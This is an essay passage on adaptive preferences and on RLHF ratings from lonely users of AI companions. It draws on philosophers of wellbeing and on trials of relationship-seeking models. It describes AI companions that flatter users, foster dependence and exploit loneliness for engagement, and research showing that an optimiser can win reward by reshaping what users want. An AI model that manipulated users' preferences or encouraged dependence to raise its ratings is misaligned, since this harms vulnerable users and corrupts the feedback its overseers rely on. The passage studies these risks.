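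In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the "mere-difference view" that being disabled makes a person different from most others but does not by itself make them worse off. If she is right, disabled people's reports that they like their lives may simply be accurate. Barnes also thinks the capability approach is bound to dismiss these reports. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes bodily health and the use of the senses, so by that standard a blind woman who likes her life seems to prefer something she should not.

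Begon answers that this misreads the list. A person who knows the world by touch is using her senses, and a dignified life does not require all five. Deaf people often miss out on a good education or job, but usually because hearing people designed the schools and workplaces. If those changed, deafness need not deprive anyone of a central capability. Chronic pain is different because changing buildings or attitudes would not remove it. An observer who feels sure that a deaf man has resigned himself to his life may therefore have mistaken an unfamiliar way of exercising a capability for the lack of one.

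Barnes proposes distrusting a preference when it clashes with the rest of the person's life, including what makes them anxious or afraid. This test works for a woman who says she wants to stay with a man she fears. But Begon points out that someone who has absorbed everyday sexism may feel no such conflict, and that people can be anxious about things they are glad to have, such as a new baby.

Begon's main contribution is to separate two things a preference might be evidence of. She calls a preference well-being adaptive if it is a poor guide to what is good for the person, and justice adaptive if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. A widow may give her food to her children because she cares more about them than about herself, or because she will need them to support her later. Her preference may then be a good guide to her interests in a terrible situation without being a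 reason to give widows less healthcare. The fox's case is the reverse, because he would be better off wanting the grapes and getting them, but nobody owes him any.

How someone elicits a preference also matters. A disabled student may turn down university because the campus would exclude her, though she would gladly go if it didn't. Her refusal is a poor guide to what she is owed, but her answer when asked if she would attend an accessible campus may be a good one. So one person, or even one preference, can be reliable for some purposes but not others.

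### Adaptation within the capability approach

The capability approach still faces the problem even though it moves away from preferences, because somebody has to decide which capabilities go on the list. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will agree on it. But if only reliable preferences count towards the agreement, and a preference is reliable only if it favours the items on the list, then the reasoning is circular and the agreement proves nothing. Begon's only requirement is that people have had an opportunity before their rejection of it counts. Someone who enters a religious order after living in comfort can say with authority that comfort is dispensable. A woman who says the same but has never had money of her own gives much weaker evidence about what everyone needs. This requirement avoids the circularity, but it gives the people who lack a capability the least say about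 it.

In *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Robeyns finds that adaptation can affect the approach at two points. If a community draws up its own list of capabilities, people who have learned to expect little may leave off things they wrongly think are out of reach. Once the list exists, someone may not know she has a capability, or may believe that people like her shouldn't use it. A theorist who respects people's freedom will then record her not using it as a free choice.

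She cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study that followed British children born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. It is still unclear how common such adaptation is. David Clark, writing about development studies, found only limited support for it in the available evidence. Researchers with large datasets can look for systematic differences by class, caste or gender, but Robeyns warns that even when they find adaptation this way, they cannot always correct the data for it.

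### Adaptation as a defect and as evidence

All sides in these disputes assume that adaptation has something to do with what is wrong in the bad cases. Dale Dorsey rejects this assumption in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018). Many philosophers start from the intuition that a preference's being adaptive is a reason to think it problematic, and they revise their theories of wellbeing or justice to fit. Dorsey argues against them using two tests. To pass the explanatory test, an account must explain why the troubling preferences are troubling. To pass the red herring test, adaptation must be part of that explanation. An account fails the second test if the fault it identifies would be just as bad in a preference that had not adapted to anything.

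Four accounts of what is wrong with adaptive preferences each rely on something other than adaptation. The first is harm. Kiln work may be bad for Jayamma, but it would be just as bad for a rich woman who took it up on a whim. The second is a lack of autonomy, because a hidden influence shaped the preference, but a clever advertiser can do that to someone with every option in the world. The third is false belief. Vasanti was wrong about her prospects, but so are many wealthy investors. The fourth is Khader's definition, which combines harm with bad conditions. A preference formed in poverty that does no harm, such as a lifelong taste for lentils, seems to have nothing wrong with it, which suggests that the harm is the problem.

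Dorsey concludes that adaptation itself is not what makes some adaptive preferences bad. That explanation passes the red herring test but fails the explanatory one, because adults who have stopped wishing to fly, or to sing at the opera, have adapted and are no worse off for it.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) answers Dorsey by identifying an error that essentially involves the loss of an option. In its example, a driver with a long commute is choosing between two cars and cares more about fuel economy than an elegant interior. If the economical car is unavailable, she has a good reason to buy the elegant one, but no reason to decide that economy matters less than elegance, because her commute is as long as before. The lack of an option affects what she should choose, but not what makes an option good. Adaptation is part of this mistake, but the mistake is in her reasoning,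 and she may still end up with a preference that suits her and love the elegant car for ten years. The argument therefore leaves Dorsey's conclusion about wellbeing intact.

It leaves open another reason to care about adaptation, which is that it may make a preference weaker evidence of what is good for the person. A thermometer above a radiator may happen to show the right temperature for the room, but it would probably have shown the same temperature in a colder room, so the reading tells us less. Likewise, deprivation can make a preference less informative without making it bad. How informative the preference is depends on how likely the person would have been to have it if the thing were not good for them.

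Bayes' rule makes this exact. When someone prefers A to B, the odds that A is better for them become

prior odds × P(prefers A, if A is better) / P(prefers A, if B is better)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is initially as likely to be better as worse for each of two users. The first has plenty of company, and would prefer A 80% of the time if it were better for him and 20% of the time if it were worse. The ratio is 4, so his preference raises the probability that A is better to 80%. The second is lonely, and would prefer A 90% of the time if it were better and 60% of the time if it were worse. The ratio is 1.5, so his preference raises the probability only to 60%. His preference still counts in favour of A, and would count for nothing only if he were equally likely to prefer A in either case.

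Whether deprivation lowers the ratio is an empirical question, and it does not always do so. A starving man's wish for bread, for example, is still excellent evidence. Preferences are more suspect when they meet Begon's condition, because the people who hold them are judging an alternative they have never had a chance to try. Better evidence can also make the history of a preference irrelevant. If a developer knew how a year of replies like A would affect Daniel, it wouldn't matter that loneliness had made him want them. Dorsey is right to that extent, but developers seldom know this, and the history of a preference is one kind of evidence they can use instead.

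If adaptation were a defect, a developer who uses ratings as data would have grounds to discard all of lonely users' ratings, including the accurate ones. That would repeat the mistake Barnes and Begon describe, in which outsiders decide that people who say they like their lives can't mean it. If adaptation is evidence, the developer should keep the ratings, trust them less where there is reason to, and check them against how the users are doing.

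Collecting more ratings will not correct an error that lonely users share. If twenty lonely users prefer A, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and their errors are independent, the combined odds that A is better are above 3,000 to 1. But if the same loneliness pushes all twenty towards A, their errors are not independent. In the extreme case, where all twenty would err together, they provide no more evidence than one user, and the odds stay at 1.5 to 1. A preference model trained on their choices would predict the next lonely user's choice very well, and the developer could easily mistake this accuracy for knowledge of what is good for that user.

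Pooling ratings creates another problem, even when every rater is right about themselves. Breakey holds that people's adaptive preferences should govern what others may do to them, but not how a society distributes opportunities. If a woman sensibly stops wanting a career because nobody would let her have one, that is no reason to deny her daughter a career. RLHF does not separate these two uses of a preference. When Daniel chooses A, he expresses a wish about his own evening, but his choice also helps determine what the assistant will offer people with better alternatives than his.

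## Whether lonely people's wishes for AI intimacy are adaptive

We need to know why Daniel chose reply A before we can judge how much his choice shows about what is good for him. Suppose he also writes, "I'd rather talk to you than go out tonight." He could have at least four different reasons for writing that.

One lonely user has concluded that people are unreliable and that friendship isn't worth the trouble, after his colleagues cancelled on him three times. Like the fox with the grapes, he thinks less of something because he couldn't get it. He also fits Colburn's account of covert influence, since he could hardly keep this opinion if he noticed that he held it only because his evenings were empty.

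Another user is making do. He would love to have dinner with his colleague, but it is eleven at night and he doesn't want to be a nuisance. Going out would mean drinking alone in a bar. He prefers a friend's company to reply A, and reply A to reply B, but the app only let him choose between the two replies.

A third man likes AI company best. Even when he had a dozen friends in his old city, he often stayed in to talk to a chatbot, and he would choose A wherever he lived.

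The fourth person hasn't had a real conversation for nine days, and he wants one so badly that he would accept anything that answers. He chooses A because it promises more than B.

Some real users resemble the man who is making do. *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI* (Shi, 2026) cites research in which older adults said they turned to AI because the people close to them weren't available, because they feared being a burden, or because they wanted to save face. They did not describe it as a preference. Other users' reasons are harder to classify. Young adults in *The Real Her?* (2025) liked AI partners because they had a steady mood, were always available, and made no emotional demands. These qualities could appeal to someone with plenty of friends, but a man who had given up on people might give the same reasons.

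| Why Daniel chooses A | If he had friends nearby | Elster: an unnoticed adjustment to what is out of reach | Khader: harmful, formed in bad conditions, open to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has decided people aren't worth the trouble | He might slowly come round to them | Yes, if he hasn't noticed why he changed his mind | Yes, if it costs him friendships |
| He is making do | He would go and see them | No, he still ranks company highest | No, this is a constrained choice |
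| He likes AI company best | He would still choose A | No, his ranking doesn't depend on his options | No, he formed the wish in good conditions |
| He will take contact from any source | He would go and see them, and might then prefer B | No, his wants have grown | Only if A is bad for him |

Showing both men the two replies again after a month of good company would help distinguish the man who is making do from the man who will take any contact. A dinner invitation would not, because both would accept. The man who was making do might still think A is nicer to read on a lonely night, while the other might find A embarrassing and pick B. The second man's ranking would then have reversed when his options changed, which breaks Elster's formal rule, even though Elster's definition doesn't cover him.

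### When deprivation increases the want

In the classic cases, such as Sen's widows, deprived people want or expect less. Isolation may instead make people want company more, as hunger makes them want food.

*Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (Tomova, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 40, who had 12 close relationships on average. Each participant spent one day alone from 9 am to 7 pm, in a room with puzzles and a stocked fridge but no phone, email or fiction. On another day they fasted for ten hours, and on a third they lived as usual. The order of the three days varied. In the evening they lay in a brain scanner, looked at pictures of their favourite social activities, their favourite foods and some flowers, and rated how much they craved company or food.

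After the day alone, 36 of the 40 participants felt lonelier than they had in the morning. Their craving for company also rose, to an average of 66 out of 100. After the fast, craving for food averaged 80 and varied less from person to person.

The brain scans support the comparison with hunger less firmly. The researchers focused on a midbrain area, rich in dopamine neurons, that becomes active when people crave food or drugs. Defined by its anatomy, this area responded no more to social pictures after isolation than after fasting (p = 0.50). The researchers found the expected difference only in the parts of the midbrain most sensitive to reward and novelty. Compared with the ordinary day, a day alone weakened the response to food pictures and did not clearly strengthen the response to social ones. Isolation may therefore narrow people's desires as much as it intensifies them.

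Two later experiments differ on whether isolation makes people want company more. Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, kept 30 women alone for eight hours and compared this with a day that included four half-hour calls to friends and family. Isolation raised their desire for contact by about 14 points out of 100, while a day without food raised their desire for food by about 35. Tomova, Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, isolated 40 teenagers for up to four hours. The teenagers became lonelier but showed no significant increase in craving for contact (p = 0.353), perhaps because they were isolated for less time.

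Daniel has been on his own for months, and none of these experiments included anyone like him. The 2020 study excluded people who lived alone or who scored above 50 on a loneliness scale that goes up to 80. Even among the remaining participants, those who were more chronically lonely tended to crave company less when they saw the pictures. The correlation was −0.37, so chronic loneliness accounted for about 14% of the variation in craving. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, a review, interprets this as a shift in which a short spell of isolation drives people to seek company but long loneliness dampens that drive. If that is right, a lonely person may at first crave company as a hungry man craves food, and later adapt to going without it, as Sen's widows adapted to their deprivation.

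But Tomova and her co-authors compared different people at one time and did not track anyone as they became lonely. They point out that people with generally weak motivation might become lonely more easily, and their lonelier participants also tended to respond less to food. Other brain research is inconsistent. *Away from the herd* describes one study in which lonely people responded less to pleasant social images and another in which they responded more to people close to them than to strangers. According to *Daily Social Isolation Maps Onto Distinctive Features of Anhedonic Behavior*, a similar experiment did not reproduce the weaker response.

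These experiments also don't show that isolated people will accept contact from any source, because nobody offered the participants an AI. People can want company more without becoming less choosy about it. Animal research provides some evidence that substitutes have limits. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* reports that mice need touch to satisfy their social need. People clearly get something from words alone, and the teenagers who could use their phones became less lonely than when they had no contact at all, but they mostly used them to message friends, not an AI.

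If craving does drive some ratings, it causes the opposite error from the one Sen worried about. The widows understated what they needed, whereas a developer that trusted a craving user's ratings would give him too much of whatever resembled company. His wish for contact would still be excellent evidence that he needed it, but much weaker evidence that A was the right kind, because he would probably have chosen the warmest reply whether or not it was good for him.

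### Exploitation, inequality and the authenticity paradox

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion apps such as Replika can exploit loneliness. They adapt the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that people hope will make them happy but that hinders their happiness. People use these apps to feel less lonely, but the company earns more the longer they stay, so it can profit by prolonging their loneliness. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox.

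They describe three ways it works. Constant affirmation teaches users to rely on the app to manage their feelings, which makes it harder to leave. The company also holds all the power. When Replika's owner, Luka, briefly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users were so distraught that moderators of Reddit forums posted suicide-prevention information. Finally, an undemanding companion can take the place of people, and users stop practising the skills that friendship requires. Some young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said they were spending more and more time with their AI partners and less with their friends.

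Muldoon and Parke say this doesn't happen to every user. They also exclude general-purpose assistants, because their makers have different financial incentives. Training Daniel's assistant on ratings could still produce part of the same effect, driven by approval rather than revenue, even if nobody at the company wants him to stay longer.

But exploitation doesn't make a wish adaptive. A pharmacist who overcharges a diabetic for insulin exploits them, but there is nothing wrong with wanting insulin. To show that lonely users want something bad for them, Muldoon and Parke have to rely on the claim that companion apps crowd out better relationships. They have some documented cases of this but no estimate of how common it is.

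If it does happen, it may happen mostly to people who have few relationships to lose. Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue something similar in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026). According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they think the right question is who benefits from AI companions and who bears the risks, not whether companions are good or bad for people in general. A person with many friends can use a companion to rehearse a difficult conversation, while an isolated person may use the same companion as their entire social life. In *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, Uğuz (2026) makes a related complaint about the business model. She suggests that children, grieving people and isolated people are ideal customers because they attach easily, though they have little else in common.

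The inequality argument gives more reason to worry about pooling ratings. A woman with a busy social life may rate A highly because she finds it charming, and it may do her no harm. But her rating also makes it more likely that Daniel will get A, and he has more to lose.

In what Shi calls the authenticity paradox, the better an AI companion meets older adults' expressed emotional needs, the more they may adjust their expectations in ways that weaken their capacity for human connection. Friends begin to seem like hard work compared with a companion that is always patient and never needs anything. Shi also considers preferences that exist before the assistant arrives, and holds that nobody can treat a preference as freely chosen if it formed under limited alternatives.

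Treating every preference formed under limited alternatives as adaptive is too broad, because everyone's alternatives are limited to some degree, including those of the girl who came to love the trombone. It also fits badly with the older adults Shi cites, who said that AI was not what they preferred. Their wish for human company seems to have survived, so there is no adapted preference to distrust, and the remedy is to give them more human company.

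Shi's paper is conceptual and has no new data on whether expectations shift. She is more persuasive on what she calls the "only option" dilemma. Safety features that tell a distressed user to contact friends or family depend on someone answering, and users who have nobody often take the suggestion as a rejection. Her own proposal, "bounded alignment", has the same problem. It could include making a companion unavailable at certain hours so that users have to look for support elsewhere. This might help Daniel, who could ring his colleague, but it would leave a housebound widow with nobody to talk to.

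### Compared with what?

Many defenders of AI companions think the fair comparison for an isolated person is with no company at all. Some critics accept this for the worst-off. In *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, the philosophers Symons and Sanwoolu argue that AI cannot replace human relationships, but concede that socially isolated people will probably be better off with artificial companions if nothing can be done about their isolation.

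*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews evidence that how well AI companions relieve loneliness depends on what they are compared with. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen human peer. That comparison may have favored the human peers, because the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

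The inequality argument and the "no company" defence can both be right because they make different comparisons. The inequality argument compares an isolated person's life with an AI to the life they would have with more human support, while the defence compares it to an evening alone. Which comparison is fair depends on whether the person could actually get that support. A ninety-year-old woman whose friends have died may not be able to, while Daniel may only need to make one phone call.

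A lonely person who can't find company tonight may be able to find it in a few months. An assistant can therefore be much better than nothing each night and still leave them worse off over the year, if the relief it gives stops them from looking. A developer who compared each conversation only with an evening alone would miss this loss.

### Whether an AI can be a friend

The worry so far has mostly been that AI company displaces something better. Displacement would do no harm if friendship with an AI could be as good as friendship with a person. The philosophers Nick Munn and Dan Weijers see no objection in principle to friendship with AI, but someone could agree with them and still doubt that any current chatbot is a friend.

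Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who studies wellbeing, takes a middle view. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* she says that ideal friends are close, enjoy doing things together, and care about each other for more than what they get out of it. Companion chatbots can't care about anyone, at least for now, so they can't be ideal friends. But many human friendships also fall short of the ideal and are still worth having because they are fun, are useful, or teach us something. Tiberius thinks chatbots are sometimes valuable in these ways, and that they help some people get better at talking to their human friends. She would still consider it a dystopia if chatbots replaced human relationships, however fun the chatbots were. She develops this view in her book *Artificially Yours* (2026).

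Her distinction suits Daniel's case well because it recognizes that an evening with the assistant can be good for him without implying that a life of such evenings would be. It also gives a reason to object to A in particular. By promising that the assistant will always be there, A presents a useful, enjoyable exchange as a relationship in which the other party cares.

Symons and Sanwoolu imagine a near future in which nobody ever feels lonely, thanks to personalised chatbots, and ask whether anything is missing from it. Public health has improved, people say they are satisfied, and their behaviour shows that they prefer chatbots to other people. The usual measures of loneliness, health and satisfaction would show no problem.

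Symons and Sanwoolu think an AI would still lack the special obligations that close relationships involve. A father owes his own daughter things that he doesn't owe other people's children. His attention is valuable partly because he has little of it, and an hour with her is an hour he can't spend elsewhere. An AI can attend to thousands of people at once and gives up nothing for any of them. If it acted as a parent to many children who were competing for the same prize, it would owe each of them special favour and all of them fairness. Human parents of two face the same conflict on a smaller scale, so this example may show only that nobody can be a parent to a very large number of children. Symons and Sanwoolu consider limiting how many people the AI can be close to, but they reply that it would still be unable to weigh different kinds of value, because AI systems optimise a single objective.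 That reply seems weak, because even if training maximises one number, the trained assistant might still be able to take both loyalty and fairness into account.

They also say that people who believe they have a close personal relationship with an AI are mistaken. If so, a contented user who wants a partner who loves him has an unfulfilled desire, even if he never finds out. A user who knows what the chatbot is and wants it anyway hasn't made that mistake. But he may lack the giving half of affiliation on Nussbaum's list, because the chatbot has no needs for him to meet. Muldoon and Parke likewise argue that caring for others can give people a sense of purpose, and that they can't get that from a companion that needs nothing.

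The people in this imagined future are not deprived in the ordinary sense. They could have human friends but would rather not, so their preference is not adaptive on Khader's definition. If their lives lack something important, the fault lies in what they prefer, as Dorsey would expect, and Daniel's wish would have the same fault whether or not loneliness had caused it.

### Which of Khader's conditions hold, and for whom

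The bad conditions are often the easiest of the three requirements in Khader's definition to establish. If Daniel writes that he hasn't spoken to anyone since Sunday, that is good evidence that he is isolated. It is weaker evidence that his wish for an AI partner began with the isolation, because the man who already preferred chatbots in his old city could write the same thing.

Harm depends on what the assistant displaces. For the ninety-year-old woman, it may displace only television, and unless it does her some other damage, her wish for its company is probably harmless. For Daniel, it could displace a friendship with his colleague. So the less company a person has, the easier it is to show that their conditions are bad, and the harder it is to show that wanting an AI companion harms them. The people most likely to be both deprived and harmed are lonely users who have someone they could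 see but have stopped trying. If Shi is right that long use weakens the capacity for friendship, it could also harm the most isolated users once company became available again. Showing this would require following them for years.

Whether the wish would change in better conditions is even harder to know. The man who is making do would leave the chat for his friends, but that would change his choice, not his preference. The man who has given up on people might come to want company again, though perhaps not quickly. If long loneliness reduces the desire for company, one pleasant dinner might not restore it, and an observer could wrongly conclude that he had never wanted friends. The man who has always liked AI company best has already lived in better conditions and kept his preference.

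A transcript leaves out most of what would settle these questions. Daniel's messages may mention his colleague, but they don't show whether she would say yes to dinner, what he does on the nights he doesn't write, or whether he enjoyed talking to chatbots before he moved. The assistant could ask, "If she rang now, would you go?" The man who is making do would say yes. The man who has given up on people and the man who prefers AI would both sincerely say no. To tell those two apart, somebody would have to know their history or see what each did when she actually rang. The ratings contain even less information, because all four men click on A.

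## Wanting, liking and benefit when the assistant shapes the wish

When Daniel clicks on reply A, he may have enjoyed reading it or he may crave more of the same, but neither would show that the reply did him any good. Wanting, liking and benefit often go together, because people tend to want what they enjoy and to enjoy much of what is good for them. But one can occur without another. Someone may finish a bag of crisps without enjoying the last handful, and physiotherapy may heal a patient who dreads every session.

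After months of nightly conversation, the assistant may have changed what Daniel wants and how he judges its replies. His later ratings would then partly measure the assistant's effect on him.

### Wanting without liking

Much of the evidence that wanting and liking are separate comes from research on addiction. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that convinced neuroscientists that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, does not produce pleasure, as they had once thought. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but they reacted to a sweet taste with the usual signs of pleasure, such as licking their lips. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without making them like it more. People with Parkinson's disease, whose brains are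 short of dopamine, still gave milkshakes normal ratings.

Robinson and Berridge theorize that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system lastingly over-reactive in some people. Reminders of the drug then trigger a stronger urge to take it, whether or not these people enjoy it more. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, and often insisted they were trying each equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

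*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* describes everyday wanting as a conscious desire with a goal, while this kind of craving depends more on cues. Daniel could have both. If asked, he would say he wants friends in his new city, but he may still feel a pull to open the app whenever he comes home to an empty flat.

None of this shows that a chatbot affects people the way cocaine does. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, how much we want something normally depends on how rewarding it is, and many exceptions involve artificial interference with dopamine, for instance by addictive drugs. Even among people who try heroin, only 25–40% become addicted, according to Robinson and Berridge.

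What a rating records depends partly on what the app asks. If Daniel gives a thumbs-up just after reading a reply, he is mostly reporting that he liked it. When he chooses between two replies, he may pick the one he likes more or the one he craves more. Opening the app again the next night is a sign of wanting. If the app asked how helpful a reply was, he would give his opinion of whether it benefited him, which could be wrong. A preference model can learn to predict any of these responses, but its score will not show which one unless the developer kept them separate in the data.

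### A month with a relationship-seeking model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether wanting and liking separate when people talk to an AI regularly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they varied how strongly a language model sought a relationship with its users. A relationship-seeking model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences, disclosed things about itself and showed interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding one was cool and formal.

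They controlled this with a steering vector. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers took an existing model, Llama-3.1-70B, and changed the activations at one layer from h to

h + λv

where v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. They used five strengths, from −1 (most avoiding) to +1 (most seeking), and at 0 the model behaved as usual. To find v, they collected pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They then adjusted v until adding it made the seeking reply more likely and the avoiding one less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse.

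A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but participants could have overridden it by asking for a different style. When simulated users did this halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. But the more relationship-seeking the vector made the model, the more the model also flattered and agreed with users, so some of the trial's results may be due to flattery rather than warmth.

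The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a strength of relationship-seeking, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so any difference between a month of use and a single session may be due to differences between the participants. Nobody in either study went entirely without AI. The table gives the main randomised comparison, between people who talked to relationship-seeking models and those who talked to relationship-avoiding ones.

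| Outcome in the four-week trial | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful the model was | No clear difference (0.22 points higher) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.04 points higher |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.83 points higher |
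| Emotional health | No measurable difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
| Social health | No measurable difference (0.04 standard deviations) |

The drop from 11 points to 4 had two roughly equal causes. People found the relationship-seeking models less engaging as the month went on, and they warmed to the relationship-avoiding ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. That seems right, but a 4-point advantage remained, so a developer who waited a month before collecting ratings would still have trained the assistant towards seeking relationships, only less strongly.

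Asking about helpfulness would have made more difference. Throughout the month, people found relationship-seeking models more engaging and likeable, but no more helpful. Daniel might likewise click on A when asked which reply he prefers, but hesitate if asked which one helped him.

The evidence on wanting is more limited. Kirk and colleagues measured it mainly with one question, asking participants each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. This sadness grew over the month in every group, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking models. But most of the growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. They may have been sad to lose it without having craved it all month.

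A test of behaviour gave less clear results. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% did. People who had talked to relationship-seeking models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye, partly because many people also said it to the coldest model. The wish for future AI companionship is better evidence that the models changed what people wanted, because the researchers accounted for how strong that wish was at the start. A single session had no such effect a month later.

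The researchers measured benefit with standard questionnaires on loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. Relationship-seeking models put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this lift faded over the weeks and did not improve their health scores. The margins of error allow only small effects, up to about 0.05 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.10 on social health. This is good evidence that warmth added little to the average person's health within a month. The comparison would miss any benefit that warm and cool models shared, so it doesn't show that talking to an AI is useless.

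People who discussed emotional topics with the AI became more reliant on it than those who discussed politics, and ended the month in slightly worse emotional health. However, their emotional health was no worse than that of the single-session group, while the people who discussed politics had better emotional health than that group. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful. This is plausible, but it relies on the comparison with the single-session group, which the researchers did not randomise.

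Moderately relationship-seeking models, at a strength of 0.5, appealed to people most and created the most attachment. The strongest setting put some people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so making it somewhat more relationship-seeking would probably have made it more popular and harder to give up.

### Who wanted more and liked less

Averages can hide opposite changes in different people, so Kirk and colleagues estimated whether liking and wanting rose or fell for each participant over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The other 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependence.

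These percentages cover everyone in the trial, including people who talked to the coldest model, so they don't mean that relationship-seeking AI made 23% of its users dependent. Its estimated effect was one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or about four percentage points. For relationship-seeking models on emotional topics compared with relationship-avoiding models on political ones, it was one in 11. The classification is also crude, because it counts a one-point drop in liking the same as a thirty-point drop and still measures wanting by the weekly question about sadness. Four answers to that question aren't enough to establish dependence in the fuller sense of relying on an assistant without benefit or at the expense of other support.

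The largest group may be harder to assess than the 23%. If Daniel wants the assistant more each week and also likes it more, all his ratings will be favorable. Things may be going well, but he may also have started to judge his evenings by a different standard.

The participants were a cross-section of UK adults, not a sample of lonely people. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Lonely people might become more attached, or benefit more, than the average participant.

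### How an assistant can change the standard

Several findings suggest that AI can change people's standards as well as their moods. In the four-week trial, relationship-seeking models moved people about 14 points out of 100 towards seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool, and people expect different things from a friend. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. This happened even when they had not chosen the AI, although its support was better only for people who had chosen it. So their preference could shift without a better experience to justify it. But participants made the next choice immediately afterwards, and the effect may fade.

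The standards people apply to each other may change too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks and included a group that used no AI. It concludes that flattering AI makes dealing with people seem harder and less rewarding over time. If that happened to Daniel, he might rate his assistant higher only because his colleague had come to seem harder to deal with.

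Standard reinforcement learning leaves this possibility out. An assistant takes actions that change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the reward function change as well. They write θ for the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for the scores that a person in that state would give. Each action can then change both the world and θ. In Daniel's case, a reply may affect both whether he calls his colleague and how much he would value the call.

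A person can then score the same events differently at different times, and the developer has to decide which scores count. In an invented example, the assistant under policy A acts as Daniel's companion for two weeks. He scores the first week 6 out of 10. By the second, he has stopped replying to his colleague and no longer minds, and he scores it 9. At the start, when he still wanted to get to know her, he would have given that second week a 4. Under policy B, the assistant encourages him to see her. The first week is awkward, and he gives it a 5. In the second they have lunch, and he gives it a 7. His standard hasn't changed, so he would have given each week the same score at the start.

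| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, by his changing standard | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Policy B, by his changing standard | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Policy A, by his starting standard | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Policy B, by his starting standard | 5 | 7 | 12 |

A wins 15 to 12 if we score each week by Daniel's judgment at the time, but loses 10 to 12 if we score every week by his starting standard. An app's weekly ratings would add up to the first result and would not reveal the second.

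Looking further ahead can make the problem worse. Suppose Daniel disliked A so much at first that he scored its first week 0, but then gave A 9 and B 7 in every later week. After three weeks B would lead by 19 to 18, but after four A would lead by 27 to 26, and its lead would keep growing. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that if a user's average score after a change in standard is clearly higher than the best average possible without it, then over a long enough period the highest total comes from changing the user.

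Looking only at the next step doesn't solve the problem, because A also scores higher in the first week, by 6 to 5. Clickbait similarly gets a click now but loses the site its readers' trust later. Looking further ahead would reveal that loss, but it would also give the system more opportunities to change people.

### Eight ways to choose a standard

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of AI alignment with a person whose standards change. They find that each either permits influence the person may not want or is too cautious to be very useful.

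| Notion of alignment | How it scores the assistant | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the user's standard at each moment | Favours changing users so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | By the standard the user ends up with | Permits any influence that the user approves of afterwards |
| Initial reward | By the standard the user started with | Can lock users into old views, or leave them unhappy later |
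| Natural shifts reward | By the standards the user would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping users develop better ones |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the standard at each moment, but the AI must not affect how standards develop | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | By the next step only | Some harmful influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | By one standard chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
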